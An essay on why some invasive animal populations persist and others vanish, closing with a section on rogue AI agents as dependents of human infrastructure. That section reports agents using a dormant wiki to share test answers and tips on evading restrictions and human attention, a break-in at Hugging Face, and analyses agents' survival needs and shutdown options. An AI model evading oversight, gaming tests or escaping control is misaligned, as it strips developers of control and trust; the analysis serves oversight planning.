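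Baltimore didn't permanently extend the repairs to the whole city. Decades later, surveys suggested that the number of rats in its neighbourhoods had changed little since the 1940s, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Crawling Around with Baltimore Street Rats*.

### Inherited resistance

Warfarin blocks an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which the body needs for blood to clot. A rat that eats enough of it dies of internal bleeding several days later. The delay is useful, because rats avoid food that quickly makes them ill but don't connect warfarin with its effects.

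In 1958, less than a decade after warfarin came into use, some brown rats on Scottish farms were surviving it. Resistant rats soon turned up on the border between England and Wales, and later in many other countries. In 2004 geneticists identified *VKORC1*, the gene for the enzyme that warfarin blocks. Many resistant rats carry a version of the gene that makes the enzyme less sensitive to the poison.

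Poisoning can spread resistance quickly. Suppose ten rats in a population of 10,000 are resistant, and each campaign kills 95% of the ordinary rats but none of the resistant ones. The first campaign leaves about 500 ordinary rats and the ten resistant ones, so resistant rats make up about 2% of the survivors. If the survivors breed back to 10,000 in the same proportions each time, a second campaign raises the share to 29% and a third to 89%. A fourth would kill only about a tenth of the rats. The example simplifies inheritance, but it shows why a poison can seem to work well for years and then suddenly fail.

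Fast breeding helps an invasive species evolve resistance to control. The population recovers between campaigns, so several rounds of selection fit into a few years. Fast breeding also produces large numbers of animals, so a rare resistant one is more likely to exist. A slow-breeding species that lost 95% of its population three times in a decade would probably disappear.

Resistance is sometimes a disadvantage where nobody is using poison. Some resistant rats in Wales needed more vitamin K in their diet than ordinary rats, which may be one reason why the gene did not become universal there. Manufacturers have also introduced stronger poisons of the same type, such as brodifacoum, which kill most warfarin-resistant rats. Some populations are now partly resistant to some of these poisons too.

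In 2011 the geneticist Ying Song and colleagues reported that some house mice in Spain and Germany carry a poison-resistant version of the gene *VKORC1* that came from interbreeding with the Algerian mouse. The two species rarely produce fertile offspring, but under heavy poisoning the resistant version was useful enough to spread from even rare crosses.

### Rats in cities today

Cities still rely mainly on poison and traps. *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) used public complaints and inspection records from 16 cities, covering about 12 years on average. Rat numbers appeared to rise in 11 cities, including Washington, San Francisco, Toronto, New York and Amsterdam. They fell in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans, and showed no clear trend in Dallas or St Louis.

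Rats increased most in cities with the most warming, the least vegetation and the densest human populations. Five factors together accounted for 66% of the differences between cities, and warming contributed about two-fifths of that. A city's wealth made little difference.

These are correlations among 16 cities, 13 of them in the United States, and denser cities also tended to have warmed more. Richardson and colleagues suggest that milder weather gives rats more time to feed and breed, especially in the colder months. That is plausible, but if milder winters were the main cause, one might expect sightings to have risen faster in winter than in summer, and they did not. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of rat numbers, although they have matched trapping results fairly well in several cities.

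New York greatly increased its use of poison between 2014 and 2019, and rat sightings rose throughout. The city may have used more poison because it had more rats, and the poison may still have slowed the rise. But an intensive poisoning campaign in Salvador, Brazil, also achieved little. New York has since begun requiring some neighbourhoods to put rubbish in containers instead of in bags on the pavement, and early figures from 2024 suggest that complaints there may have fallen.

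Lee concludes in *We don't need a better rat trap* that cities have either not found a lasting way to eliminate rats or not used one widely, and that researchers don't agree on why. Richardson and colleagues think most cities will probably never get rid of all their rats.

### What eradication requires

People have nonetheless eradicated rats from hundreds of islands. Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien, in *Eradication or control for vertebrate pests?* (1995), list three conditions that any eradication must meet. The method must put every breeding animal at risk. It must remove animals faster than they can replace themselves, at every population size. And no new animals may arrive.

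The first condition is much stricter than it sounds. Suppose an island has 50,000 rats and each has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping the poison. On average five will survive, and the chance that none does is below 1%. For a 95% chance of killing them all, each rat's chance of escape must be about one in a million. A method can therefore control rats very well and still be nearly useless for eradicating them, for instance if a few live in a cave the bait doesn't reach.

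An attempt to eradicate Pacific rats from Henderson Island, in the South Pacific, nearly succeeded. In August 2011 conservationists dropped poison across the island's 43 square kilometres to kill tens of thousands of rats. The following March, a visitor saw a single rat, and the population later recovered. Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, compared the DNA of rats from before and after the operation and estimated that 60 to 80 had survived. They found no sign that the survivors were resistant to the poison, and they ruled out new arrivals from elsewhere.

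Fast breeding matters most for the second condition. As animals become scarce, trappers spend more time and money on each one they catch, while the survivors have more food and breed faster. A programme that removes 90% of the rats in its first year may then stall because the remaining rats breed as fast as people can find them.

Island teams avoid this by working quickly. Helicopters usually spread bait in overlapping strips so that every rat's territory contains some. On temperate islands, teams do this in winter, when natural food is scarce and few rats are breeding. Most rats die within weeks, too short a time for even 3% weekly growth to add many. How fast the rats reproduce matters again only if some survive.

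The third condition is easiest to meet on remote islands. South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, is the largest place from which people have eradicated rats. Teams baited more than 1,000 square kilometres in stages between 2011 and 2015, and found no rats in a final survey in 2018. Glaciers divided the infested land into separate areas, so rats couldn't easily return to treated areas. Visiting ships can still carry rats ashore, so inspectors check the ships and their cargo.

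*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz et al., 2022) counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates from 998 islands, with a success rate of 88%. That rate covers goats, cats and other animals as well as rodents, though rodents account for much of the growth in such projects since the 1980s. The rate is not the chance of success on a randomly chosen island, because people mostly attempt eradications where they expect to succeed.

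House mice are often harder to eradicate than rats because they have smaller territories, so a small gap in the bait can spare some of them. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, a large and carefully planned operation in 2021 seemed to have worked until a camera recorded a mouse that December. Eradication is also difficult on warm islands, where rats may breed all year and land crabs eat the bait.

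### Why Alberta has no rats but cities do

Alberta, in western Canada, has met the same three conditions without being an island. Brown rats spread west across the prairies in the first half of the twentieth century and reached the province's eastern border in 1950. The provincial government set up a control zone about 29 kilometres wide along some 600 kilometres of that border. Inspectors searched farms and poisoned the rats they found, first with arsenic and then mainly with warfarin. They dealt with hundreds of infestations a year in the 1950s, and then the number fell steeply.

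Geography helped a great deal, because mountains in the west, cold forest in the north and thinly settled grassland in the south leave rats few other routes into the province. Rats still arrive in lorries and trains, but usually alone or in small groups. In 2012 a colony became established in a rubbish dump at Medicine Hat, and workers exterminated it.

The rats' dependence on people also made them easier to control. Brown rats cannot easily survive a prairie winter in open country, so those near the border lived in farm buildings, haystacks and dumps. Inspectors knew to look there and could visit every such place in the zone. They would have had little chance of reaching all the rats if some had been able to live in the surrounding grassland.

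Alberta also had the advantage of stopping rats before they settled in its cities, so it has never had to remove them from a place like New York or London.

Established city rats are hard to eliminate because a city meets none of the three conditions. Many rats live in sewers, walls and private buildings that officials can't easily enter. Control teams rarely kill rats fast enough across the whole city to outpace breeding, and budgets and priorities change from year to year. Rats from untreated neighbourhoods can also recolonise treated ones, as Richardson and colleagues warn, particularly if a city concentrates its efforts on wealthier districts. The Baltimore rats almost never changed blocks, but even rare moves can refill an empty block over several years. Even if a city killed every rat, ships, trains and lorries would eventually bring more, and one pregnant female can found a new colony.

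## Comparing lasting invaders with similar species that vanished

Some populations that vanished had the same three traits as house mice, rats and house sparrows. Crediting success to a trait that failed populations had just as often is survivorship bias.

### What a list of survivors leaves out

Suppose people carried 100 species to a new continent, and ten of them lasted a century. All the numbers in this table are invented.

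| | Lasted a century | Vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Has all three traits | 9 | 81 |
| Lacks at least one | 1 | 9 |

Nine of the ten survivors have all three traits, but so do 81 of the 90 vanished species, so a species had a 10% chance of lasting with or without them. If instead only 9 of the vanished species had all three traits, half of the species with the traits would have lasted (9 of 18), against about 1% of the rest (1 of 82). Someone who looked only at the ten survivors could not tell these two cases apart.

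The first situation is plausible because animals that live near people are more likely to travel with them. Capellini and colleagues also found that people favoured fast breeders when they introduced mammals.

Some populations also survive by luck. If every introduced population had the same 2% chance of dying out each year, about 13 in 100 would still be there after a century, with no shared trait that explained their survival.

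One remedy is to compare a survivor with a close relative that arrived in the same region at about the same time. The two share much of their biology, so the remaining differences are better clues. North America has two such pairs of birds.

### The crested myna and the starling

The crested myna is a black bird in the starling family, about the size of an American robin and native to central and southern China. *The Crested Myna, or Chinese Starling, in the Pacific Northwest* (Scheffer and Cottam, 1935) collects the early records from Vancouver, where two pairs were seen in 1897. Nobody knows how they got there. In one story a cage broke open while dockers were unloading it, and in another a ship's captain grew tired of the noise and put the birds ashore.

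A local naturalist put the peak in 1925 at 6,000 to 7,000 birds. Going from four birds to 6,500 in 28 years would require growth of about 30% a year, although later escapes may have added to the total. Scheffer and Cottam also cite a report of more than 20,000, so the peak is uncertain.

The mynas lived close to people. They nested in eaves, chimneys and drainpipes, or in woodpecker holes on cleared land outside the city, and their largest winter roost was at one of Vancouver's busiest junctions. They also had a varied diet. They fed in gardens and grain fields, and *The Extinction of Vancouver's Crested Mynahs* (Grady 2008) describes them scavenging around takeaway restaurants.

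Grady puts the number of crested mynas in Vancouver at 906 in 1971, 630 in 1980, 98 in 1985 and about six in 2002. Szabo, a curator at the city's Beaty Biodiversity Museum, cites an estimate of 5,000 to 6,000 for the early 1970s. Grady's 1985 figure comes from a Christmas bird count, which would miss some birds. If the 1971 figure also comes from such a count, that could explain part of the gap. Cars apparently killed the last two mynas within days of each other in February 2003, according to Animal People's *R.I.P. Vancouver crested mynas*.

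The population had lasted about 106 years. In 2000, when only a few birds were left, it would have passed the century test for a lasting population.

The European starling, by contrast, spread across North America. People released 60 in New York in 1890 and 40 more in 1891, and their descendants had reached Vancouver by about 1950. That is nearly 4,000 kilometres in 60 years, or about 65 kilometres a year. The Canadian Encyclopedia credits the starling's success to its omnivorous diet and its ability to live with humans, but the crested myna had both traits too.

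Cold may have hindered the myna. Johnson's 1972 thesis, *Thermal adaptation in North American Sturnidae*, compared mynas and starlings around Vancouver. The mynas spent less time incubating their eggs than the starlings did, and fewer of their eggs hatched. Their nestlings grew more slowly, their plumage kept in less heat, and captive mynas needed more energy in cold weather. Grady writes that mynas incubated for only about half the day and that only about two eggs per clutch hatched.

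The climate also seems to have limited how often mynas bred in Vancouver. Scheffer and Cottam followed a pair whose young became independent 66 days after the pair first appeared at a nest box. They doubted that mynas could regularly raise a second brood there, although an earlier writer had reported two broods a year in China.

But cold can't be the whole explanation, because the mynas had multiplied in the same climate for decades. Grady blames starlings for the decline, since they ate the same foods and took over the best nest sites. However, the decline may have started before starlings arrived. Szabo dates it to the 1950s, when starlings arrived, but Scheffer and Cottam had found the myna's range static or shrinking by 1935, and Animal People puts the start of the decline at about 1930.

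The two causes may have worked together, because a bird that raises few young is less able to make up for lost nest sites. Nobody has tested this, and Johnson lists competition, human interference and food shortage among the factors the thesis did not investigate.

The starlings also had a better start than the mynas. About a hundred starlings began on the edge of a continent with vast areas of farmland, while the mynas began with perhaps four birds in a city hemmed in by sea and mountains. Scheffer and Cottam thought the mynas could spread only to the south-east.

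### The tree sparrow and the house sparrow

The Eurasian tree sparrow is a close relative of the house sparrow. On 25 April 1870 a newspaper editor, Carl Daenzer, released some German birds in a park in St. Louis, Missouri. Most accounts give the number as 20, while the Missouri Department of Conservation's *Avian Aliens* gives 20 to 34. Every Eurasian tree sparrow in North America probably descends from them.

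House sparrows were established in Brooklyn by 1853. People then released more sparrows from Europe in many places and moved birds already in America to new towns. By the early twentieth century, house sparrows lived from coast to coast.

The tree sparrow spread very little from St. Louis in its first hundred years, reaching only about 125 kilometres further north by 1970, according to *Range expansion by Passer montanus in North America* (Burnett, Roberts and colleagues, 2017). It is becoming more numerous, and the centre of its range moved north by about 3.3 kilometres a year between 1951 and 2014. *1870*, a local history from Lafayette Square Archives, puts the whole population at about 15,000, in and around St. Louis, western Illinois and south-eastern Iowa.

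The usual explanation is competition from house sparrows, which took over urban St. Louis soon after the tree sparrows arrived, though accounts differ on the date. The Missouri Department of Conservation's *The Eurasian Tree Sparrow* describes house sparrows as already spreading into the city in 1870, while the Lafayette Square Archives dates their arrival to 1878. On several small British islands, tree sparrows disappeared after house sparrows arrived. Tree sparrows can live in towns, as they do in East Asia. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has removed house sparrows from part of the Midwest to see whether tree sparrows move in.

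Caution about new foods may also have slowed the tree sparrow's spread. *Eurasian tree sparrows are more food neophobic and habituate to novel objects* (Krajcir, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 wild-caught tree sparrows with 22 house sparrows from an earlier experiment. After a night without food, each bird had an hour to feed from a dish that either held an unfamiliar food, such as peanut butter or kiwi fruit, or had a strange object on or near it, such as a plastic egg. The two species reacted similarly to strange objects, but the tree sparrows took longer to try new foods.

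This result is weak evidence. The tree sparrows came from rural Illinois in March and the house sparrows from suburban Louisiana in summer, so place or season could explain the difference. Caution could also be a result of staying put rather than the cause. In some other invasive species, animals at the edge of an expanding range are bolder about food than those at its centre.

Unlike the crested myna, which died out, the tree sparrow has lasted for more than 150 years from a single release of at most a few dozen birds. Because both the tree sparrow and the house sparrow have lasted, comparing them can help explain why some invaders spread, but not why they last. The tree sparrow also shows that a population can last without a large range.

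### How often established birds collapse

In *Severe and rapid population declines in exotic birds*, Aagaard and Lockwood (2016) examined 68 introduced bird populations in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami, using data from Christmas Bird Counts, in which volunteers record every bird they see or hear in one day within a circle 15 miles across. The study classed a population as collapsed if it fell by at least 90% within ten years of its peak and stayed that low for at least three years.

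Of the 68 populations, 44 had declined at some point and 16 (24%) had collapsed. The collapses took 3.8 years on average. Four of the 16 later recovered, six stayed low, and six recovered partly before falling again or disappearing. Aagaard and Lockwood had excluded declines that hunting or control clearly caused, so deliberate killing probably explains few of these collapses.

Being common in towns did not reliably protect a bird species from collapse. The common myna, which lives around people in much of the world, collapsed in Hawaii. House sparrows did not collapse at any of the three places where the study covered them, but they came close. In Los Angeles their numbers fell by 97% in about four years and stayed that low for two years, one year short of the threshold for a collapse. In Miami they fell by 99% in about nine years and stayed low for one year. In Hawaii they fell by 96% over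 17 years, which was too slow to count as a collapse.

Collapses may also be less frequent than reported, because Aagaard and Lockwood measured each fall from a peak, the method that produced false busts in the simulations by Strayer and colleagues. The highest count is often a fluke. Suppose a steady population usually yields a count of 100, but one winter a huge flock happens to roost inside the circle and the count is 1,000. The next three ordinary counts would look like a lasting 90% collapse. Aagaard and Lockwood simulated errors in every count, which should reduce the problem but can't identify every fluke.

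In Hawaii, three of 12 declining native bird species had collapsed by the same definition, compared with ten of 28 declining introduced populations. With so few species, the difference could easily be chance, so these collapses may have little to do with being introduced.

Aagaard and Lockwood's definition of collapse also excludes slow extinctions. If Vancouver had 6,500 crested mynas in 1925, Grady's figures imply that they took roughly half a century to decline by 90%. The population died out without ever meeting the definition, while four populations that did meet it recovered.

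In *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, Simberloff and Gibbons (2004) looked for population crashes among established introduced species. They found that large populations occasionally collapse, but that researchers have rarely tested why. Two species seem to collapse repeatedly, the giant African snail and the pondweed *Elodea canadensis*. Disease may explain the snail's collapses, but nobody has explained the pondweed's.

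Several other well-known collapses may have been temporary lows in a regular cycle, like the years between mouse plagues. Simberloff and Gibbons add that such a low can become permanent on a small island. Several more crashes that seemed spontaneous probably followed the arrival of a competitor. The crested myna's decline may be one of them.

### Introduction effort, location and chance

The traits of a species may matter less than how many animals people released, and where. Moulton and Cropper (2019) found no sign that larger founding groups of birds were more likely to establish. But Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* (2020) and found a strong effect. They attribute the earlier result to flawed statistics.

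Location may matter even more. *Location-level processes drive the establishment of alien bird populations worldwide* (Redding, Pigot and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 4,000 introductions of about 700 bird species. Conditions at the place of release predicted establishment better than the number of founders or the species' traits did. Birds did better where the environment resembled their native range and where other introduced species had already settled. A species' traits alone would therefore not explain why it succeeded in one place and failed in another.

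*Climate matching drives spread rate but not establishment success in recent unintentional bird introductions*, a study of Spain and Portugal by Abellán, Tella and colleagues, partly contradicts this. It used a century of records, mostly of escaped cage birds. Whether a species established depended mainly on introduction effort and the time since its first introduction. Having a climate similar to the species' native one made no clear difference to establishment, but it was the best predictor of how fast the species spread. The region's mild climate might explain the different result, because few birds there would meet conditions they couldn't survive.

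The crested myna fits the Iberian pattern well, because it became established in a colder place than its homeland and then hardly spread. The tree sparrow fits poorly. It comes from a continent with plenty of cold winters and farmland, yet hardly spread in the Midwest for a century.

Abellán and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that living near people helps birds as much as it seems to. Of the 26 species that established, only ten did so first in towns, and all ten were popular cage birds. They may have started in towns because more birds are caged there, so more escape. Jeschke and Strayer found that an association with people helped even after they allowed for introduction effort, but counts of escaped pets are always incomplete.

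Introduction effort should matter less as time passes. Once a population numbers in the thousands, it makes little difference whether it began with 20 birds or 200, except that inbreeding in a small founding group can do lasting harm. But releases in many places can give a species many separate populations from the start, an advantage the house sparrow had over the tree sparrow in North America.

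### The cases side by side

The table below compares the main cases. The trait descriptions are rough judgements. "Sites" means places where the population could die out without necessarily dying out at the others.

| Population | Dependence on people | Generalism | Breeding | Range | Separate sites | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House mouse, worldwide | High in most places | Broad diet, many climates | Fast | Most of the inhabited world | Very many | Has lasted for millennia |
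| House mouse, St Kilda | High | Broad diet | Fast | One small island group | One | Died out within about eight years of the evacuation |
| Field mouse, St Kilda | Low | Broad diet, lives outdoors | Fast | One small island group | One | Still there |
| House sparrow, North America | High | Broad diet, many climates | Fast | Most of the continent | Very many | Has lasted since the 1850s, with recent declines |
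| Tree sparrow, North America | Moderate | Fairly broad diet, wary of new foods | Fast | Parts of a few Midwestern states | Many, close together | Has lasted since 1870 |
| Starling, North America | Moderate | Broad diet, many climates | Fairly fast | Most of the continent | Very many | Has lasted since 1890 |
| Crested myna, Vancouver | High | Broad diet, poorly suited to cold | Slower than in China | One city and nearby farmland | Few, close together | Died out in 2003 |
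| Black rat, north-western Europe after Rome | High | Broad diet, needed buildings | Fast | Several provinces | Many, linked by trade | Died out or nearly so |
| Black rat, eastern North America | High | Broad diet | Fast | Coastal settlements | Many, linked by ships | Brown rats largely replaced it |
| German cockroach, worldwide | Total | Broad diet, indoors only | Fast | Most of the inhabited world | Very many | Has lasted for about 2,000 years |
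| Corncockle, north-western Europe | High | Grain fields only | One crop of seed a year | Large | Very many, sown with similar seed | Disappeared from most fields |

Fast breeding is the weakest explanation for these outcomes, because nearly all the animals that vanished bred quickly. It probably helped many of them become established and recover from bad years, but it could not make up for a lost habitat or a stronger competitor.

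A broad diet is little better at predicting which invaders last. The house mice on St Kilda, the crested mynas and both populations of black rats all ate many foods. The ability to live in more kinds of places is a better predictor. St Kilda's field mice could live outdoors alongside a competitor, and starlings coped with cold better than mynas did. The German cockroach is an exception, because it has lasted two thousand years without being able to live outdoors.

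Dependence on people fits the record best of the three, but it only helps explain when populations grow and shrink. House mice spread as villages did, black rats declined with Roman trade, and corncockle vanished when farmers cleaned their seed. Dependence on people does not predict that a population will last, since every population in the table that vanished depended heavily on people. It also does not explain why brown rats replaced black rats in American ports, where people kept feeding both.

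Populations that depend on people seem to last when they occupy very many sites and people are unlikely to withdraw support from all of them at once. Corncockle occupied many sites but lacked steady support. This condition accounts for more of the cases than any single trait does, but it is partly circular, because a large range can be a result of lasting as well as a cause. The tree sparrow is a useful case because it has lasted despite a small range, although its farms and parks still give it far more separate places to live than the mice on St Kilda had.

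We can't use these cases to estimate how often invasions succeed, because they are the ones that drew enough attention to be recorded. Vancouver's birdwatchers ran a telephone hotline for sightings of the last mynas, but nobody did that for the many cage birds that escaped, bred for a few years and disappeared.

### Testing which traits last a century

More matched pairs could give stronger evidence about whether a trait matters. If a trait made no difference, the species with more of it would still do better in about half of all pairs. It would do better in both of two pairs a quarter of the time, but in all of five pairs only one time in 32. The two species in each pair would also need similar numbers of founders and similar places of release, which neither of the two North American pairs had.

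A larger study would start from a list of introductions that includes the failures. Part of that list exists for birds. *The global avian invasions atlas, a database of alien bird distributions worldwide* (Dyer, Redding and Blackburn, 2017) contains 27,723 records of 971 introduced species in 230 countries and territories, the oldest from about 6000 BC. A test of persistence also needs the year each lost population died out, which nobody recorded for many of them. The results might also mostly describe islands, since more than two-thirds of bird introductions were to islands, according to Clout.

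Many populations are too young to have lasted a century. A flock of parakeets that escaped in 1970 and is still breeding has survived for 56 years, so it is neither a success nor a failure by that standard. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Here, the method counts the parakeets as having survived for 56 years and makes no assumption about what happens next. Leaving young populations out would waste evidence, and counting them as successes would overstate how often introduced species last.

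Researchers would need to measure each species' traits in its native range, using data from before its introduction, so that a bird doesn't count as a generalist merely because it has spread. They would also need to analyse the first decades after introduction separately from later ones.

The study would have to be large, because statisticians often suggest at least ten extinctions for each factor in an analysis like this. With five factors (three traits, introduction effort and climate), researchers would want about 50 extinctions. If a fifth of established populations died out within a century, researchers would need full histories of about 250 populations. They would actually need more, because related species often share traits and fates.

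Competitors and human support would be the hardest factors to include because they change over time. A study that recorded conditions only at the time of release would show no starlings in Vancouver in the 1890s and would leave out their arrival half a century later.

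## Human infrastructure as a habitat for rogue AI agents

Rogue AI agents would depend on people for computers, much as house mice depend on them for grain and shelter. There is no real population of these agents to study, so any forecast has to start from what an agent needs to run and who controls those resources.

### What a running agent needs

An AI agent consists of a model and a smaller program that passes information to the model and carries out the actions the model outputs. The smaller program runs on almost any computer, but the model needs far more powerful hardware. An agent can run its own copy of the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, on whatever processors it can reach. Or it can send requests over the internet to a model that a company runs, in which case it needs only a cheap computer and a working account.

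The speeds in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that someone has already found the agent.

| Need | Who supplies it | Who could withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Chip makers, cloud companies, owners of private machines | The cloud company or the owner | Minutes for a known machine, but years if only the supply of new chips stops |
| Electricity | Power companies, owners of buildings | The same, or a government | Seconds at one site, or days if it has backup generators |
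| Network access | Internet providers | Providers, owners or a government | Minutes for one machine, but a worldwide cut would be slow and incomplete |
| Money or stolen access | Customers and payment firms, or the victims of a break-in | Banks, cloud companies, victims | Minutes to days |
| Weights the agent holds | A developer that published them, or a thief | Only whoever controls each machine with a copy | No general recall is possible |
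| A company's model, reached over the internet | The company | The company | Minutes to hours |

Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics chips, the processors that do most AI computing, but running the finished model takes only a few (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). The weights of the best openly released models come to about one terabyte. They fit on an ordinary disk, but to run at a useful speed, the model must fit in the processors' own memory. A high-end graphics card for a home computer has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte would fill more than 30 of them. Most private machines could therefore run only smaller, weaker models, while a single rack in a company's server room could run the best open ones.

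One copy of the weights can run many agents at once, so survival depends more on how many separate places have a working copy than on how many agents are running.

Cutting the power stops an agent but doesn't destroy it. A mouse dies after a week without food, but an agent's files are still on the disk when the power returns. An agent that holds its own weights could also keep running on a machine that had lost its internet connection, though it could no longer spread or earn money.

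Weights are the hardest item on the list to take back, because once a developer has published them, anyone may have a copy. Barnett adds that even if a developer deleted every copy of an unpublished model, it might be unable to prove this to other governments. But if an agent relies on a company's model, the company can cut it off by closing its account or retiring the model.

### The agents on DseWiki

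In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents began using DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents shared answers to test questions and advice on getting round restrictions and avoiding human attention.

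Independent researchers known as the Nightingale Collective found the pages in late August. *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters) made the case public on 4 September. Accounts of its size range from 15,000 edits to 18,000 posts, over six weeks to two months. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents signed with 3,700 different names, and that OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own.

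The wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents responded by making backup pages and telling each other where to look. The activity later stopped abruptly, after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers infer that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The evidence is circumstantial, but it fits where the edits came from. About 98.5% of them came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

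The moderator controlled only the place where the agents left messages. OpenAI and its cloud supplier controlled the processors, the electricity and the model, so they could stop the agents altogether. The agents on DseWiki were therefore using neglected infrastructure but not supporting themselves. The 3,700 names probably belonged to short-lived agents that OpenAI kept starting. If so, the group resembled a pack of feral dogs that survives only because new strays join it.

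More sites soon turned up. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits that agents made between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most of these finds consisted of a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not tie most of the new sites to any company. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI agents had tried to edit its pages and had probably left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, the notes did not appear to lead to any coordination.

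In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI called the wiki incident an instance of misalignment, meaning that the agents acted against their developer's intentions. Benton reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the company also sent the European Commission an incident report.

The case suggests that finding agents can take much longer than stopping them. Whoever ended the activity seems to have done so quickly, but by then the agents had been posting for weeks on a site that hardly anyone read. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Seetharaman and Satter report that the attack went undetected for more than a week. Those agents were running on computers that their developer was paying for, so agents on a stranger's forgotten server could plausibly go unnoticed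 for longer.

### No wild population

The argument that rogue agents could last as house mice have rests on several premises, the first of which concerns how much they would depend on people. The agents would depend on people entirely, because software has no natural habitat. Some rats and house mice, by contrast, live on uninhabited islands.

Even the German cockroach is more self-sufficient than an agent would be. Cockroaches can reproduce on kitchen scraps, whereas an agent can copy its weights but can't make the processor that runs them. Cockroaches could breed for a while in an abandoned building that still had warmth and food, but agents in an abandoned data centre would stop when the generators ran out of fuel.

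Processors also wear out. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, then out of a million chips, about 350,000 would still work after ten years, 5,000 after fifty, and fewer than 30 after a century. This failure rate is invented, but at any realistic rate almost all the chips would eventually fail. Disks decay too, so a dormant copy of an agent would not last forever.

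Replacing chips requires one of the most complicated industries in the world. Barnett notes that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that these plants depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. A population of agents could not fall back on a simpler method the way a mouse can switch from wheat to weed seeds.

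Automation could eventually end rogue AI agents' dependence on people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five "survival dependencies" of an advanced, out-of-control AI system: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. The system would need all five to function globally, although some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. Robots and production are on the list because a system that controlled them could maintain and replace its own hardware. If AI systems one day ran mines, chip plants and power stations without human workers, they could outlive human support. Such agents would have little in common with mice in a barn, and the record of invasive species would be a poor guide to them.

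### The cost of switching everything off

The next premise is that people will keep their computers running for their own reasons. People kept storing grain for thousands of years, even though it fed mice, because they needed the grain. They have at least as strong a reason to keep their computers on, and plans for turning them off help show how strong it is.

Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research institute. In this scenario, a rogue AI has spread across the world and threatens a catastrophe, and the United States wants to act alone and at short notice. Vermeer finds that no single switch would turn off the internet.

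One option is to attack the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Even after that, an agent could still use the numerical addresses directly.

Another option is to disconnect cables. Networks exchange traffic at more than a thousand sites around the world, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to stop all traffic in time to matter, because satellites and private links would remain. A third, more desperate option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse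 damages electronics. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings might shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

Vermeer expects that shutting down the internet without preparation would cause massive economic harm, because finance, industrial controls, public safety and traffic systems rely on it, but gives no dollar figure. The world economy produces a little over $300 billion in goods and services a day. If a shutdown stopped a tenth of that, which is only a guess, it would cost about $30 billion a day, or nearly $1 trillion a month, not counting any deaths.

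Gruetzemacher ranks possible responses by severity. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next class includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. In the most severe class, governments cut power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something even worse. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

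So people would probably switch off computing everywhere only if they believed the alternative was a disaster on the same scale. Agents that quietly used some spare capacity would give them no reason to believe this. For those agents, a sudden end to all human support, like the evacuation of St Kilda, is unlikely as long as industrial society lasts.

### Removing agents but keeping computers

Rogue agents wouldn't necessarily last as long as the infrastructure they depend on. Farmers in north-western Europe kept growing wheat but got rid of corncockle, a weed that grew among it, by cleaning their seed. People might get rid of rogue agents in a similar way, by withdrawing support only from them.

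The people and companies that run this infrastructure already have many of the means to act against a rogue agent. A cloud company can close one account out of millions, a bank can freeze a payment, and the owner of a hacked computer can wipe it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strict identity checks at the services a rogue agent would be likely to use, such as cloud companies, online banks and freelance work websites. These checks would make it harder for an agent to rent new machines, much as sowing clean seed kept corncockle out of the next year's field.

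Corncockle was an easy target in some ways, though, because a machine could separate its seeds from the wheat. Rogue agents may be harder to distinguish from the agents that work for paying customers. A rogue agent that rented its computing honestly and paid on time would be a customer, and the cloud company would lose money by evicting it. Someone whose computers the agent had broken into would have a much stronger motive to remove it.

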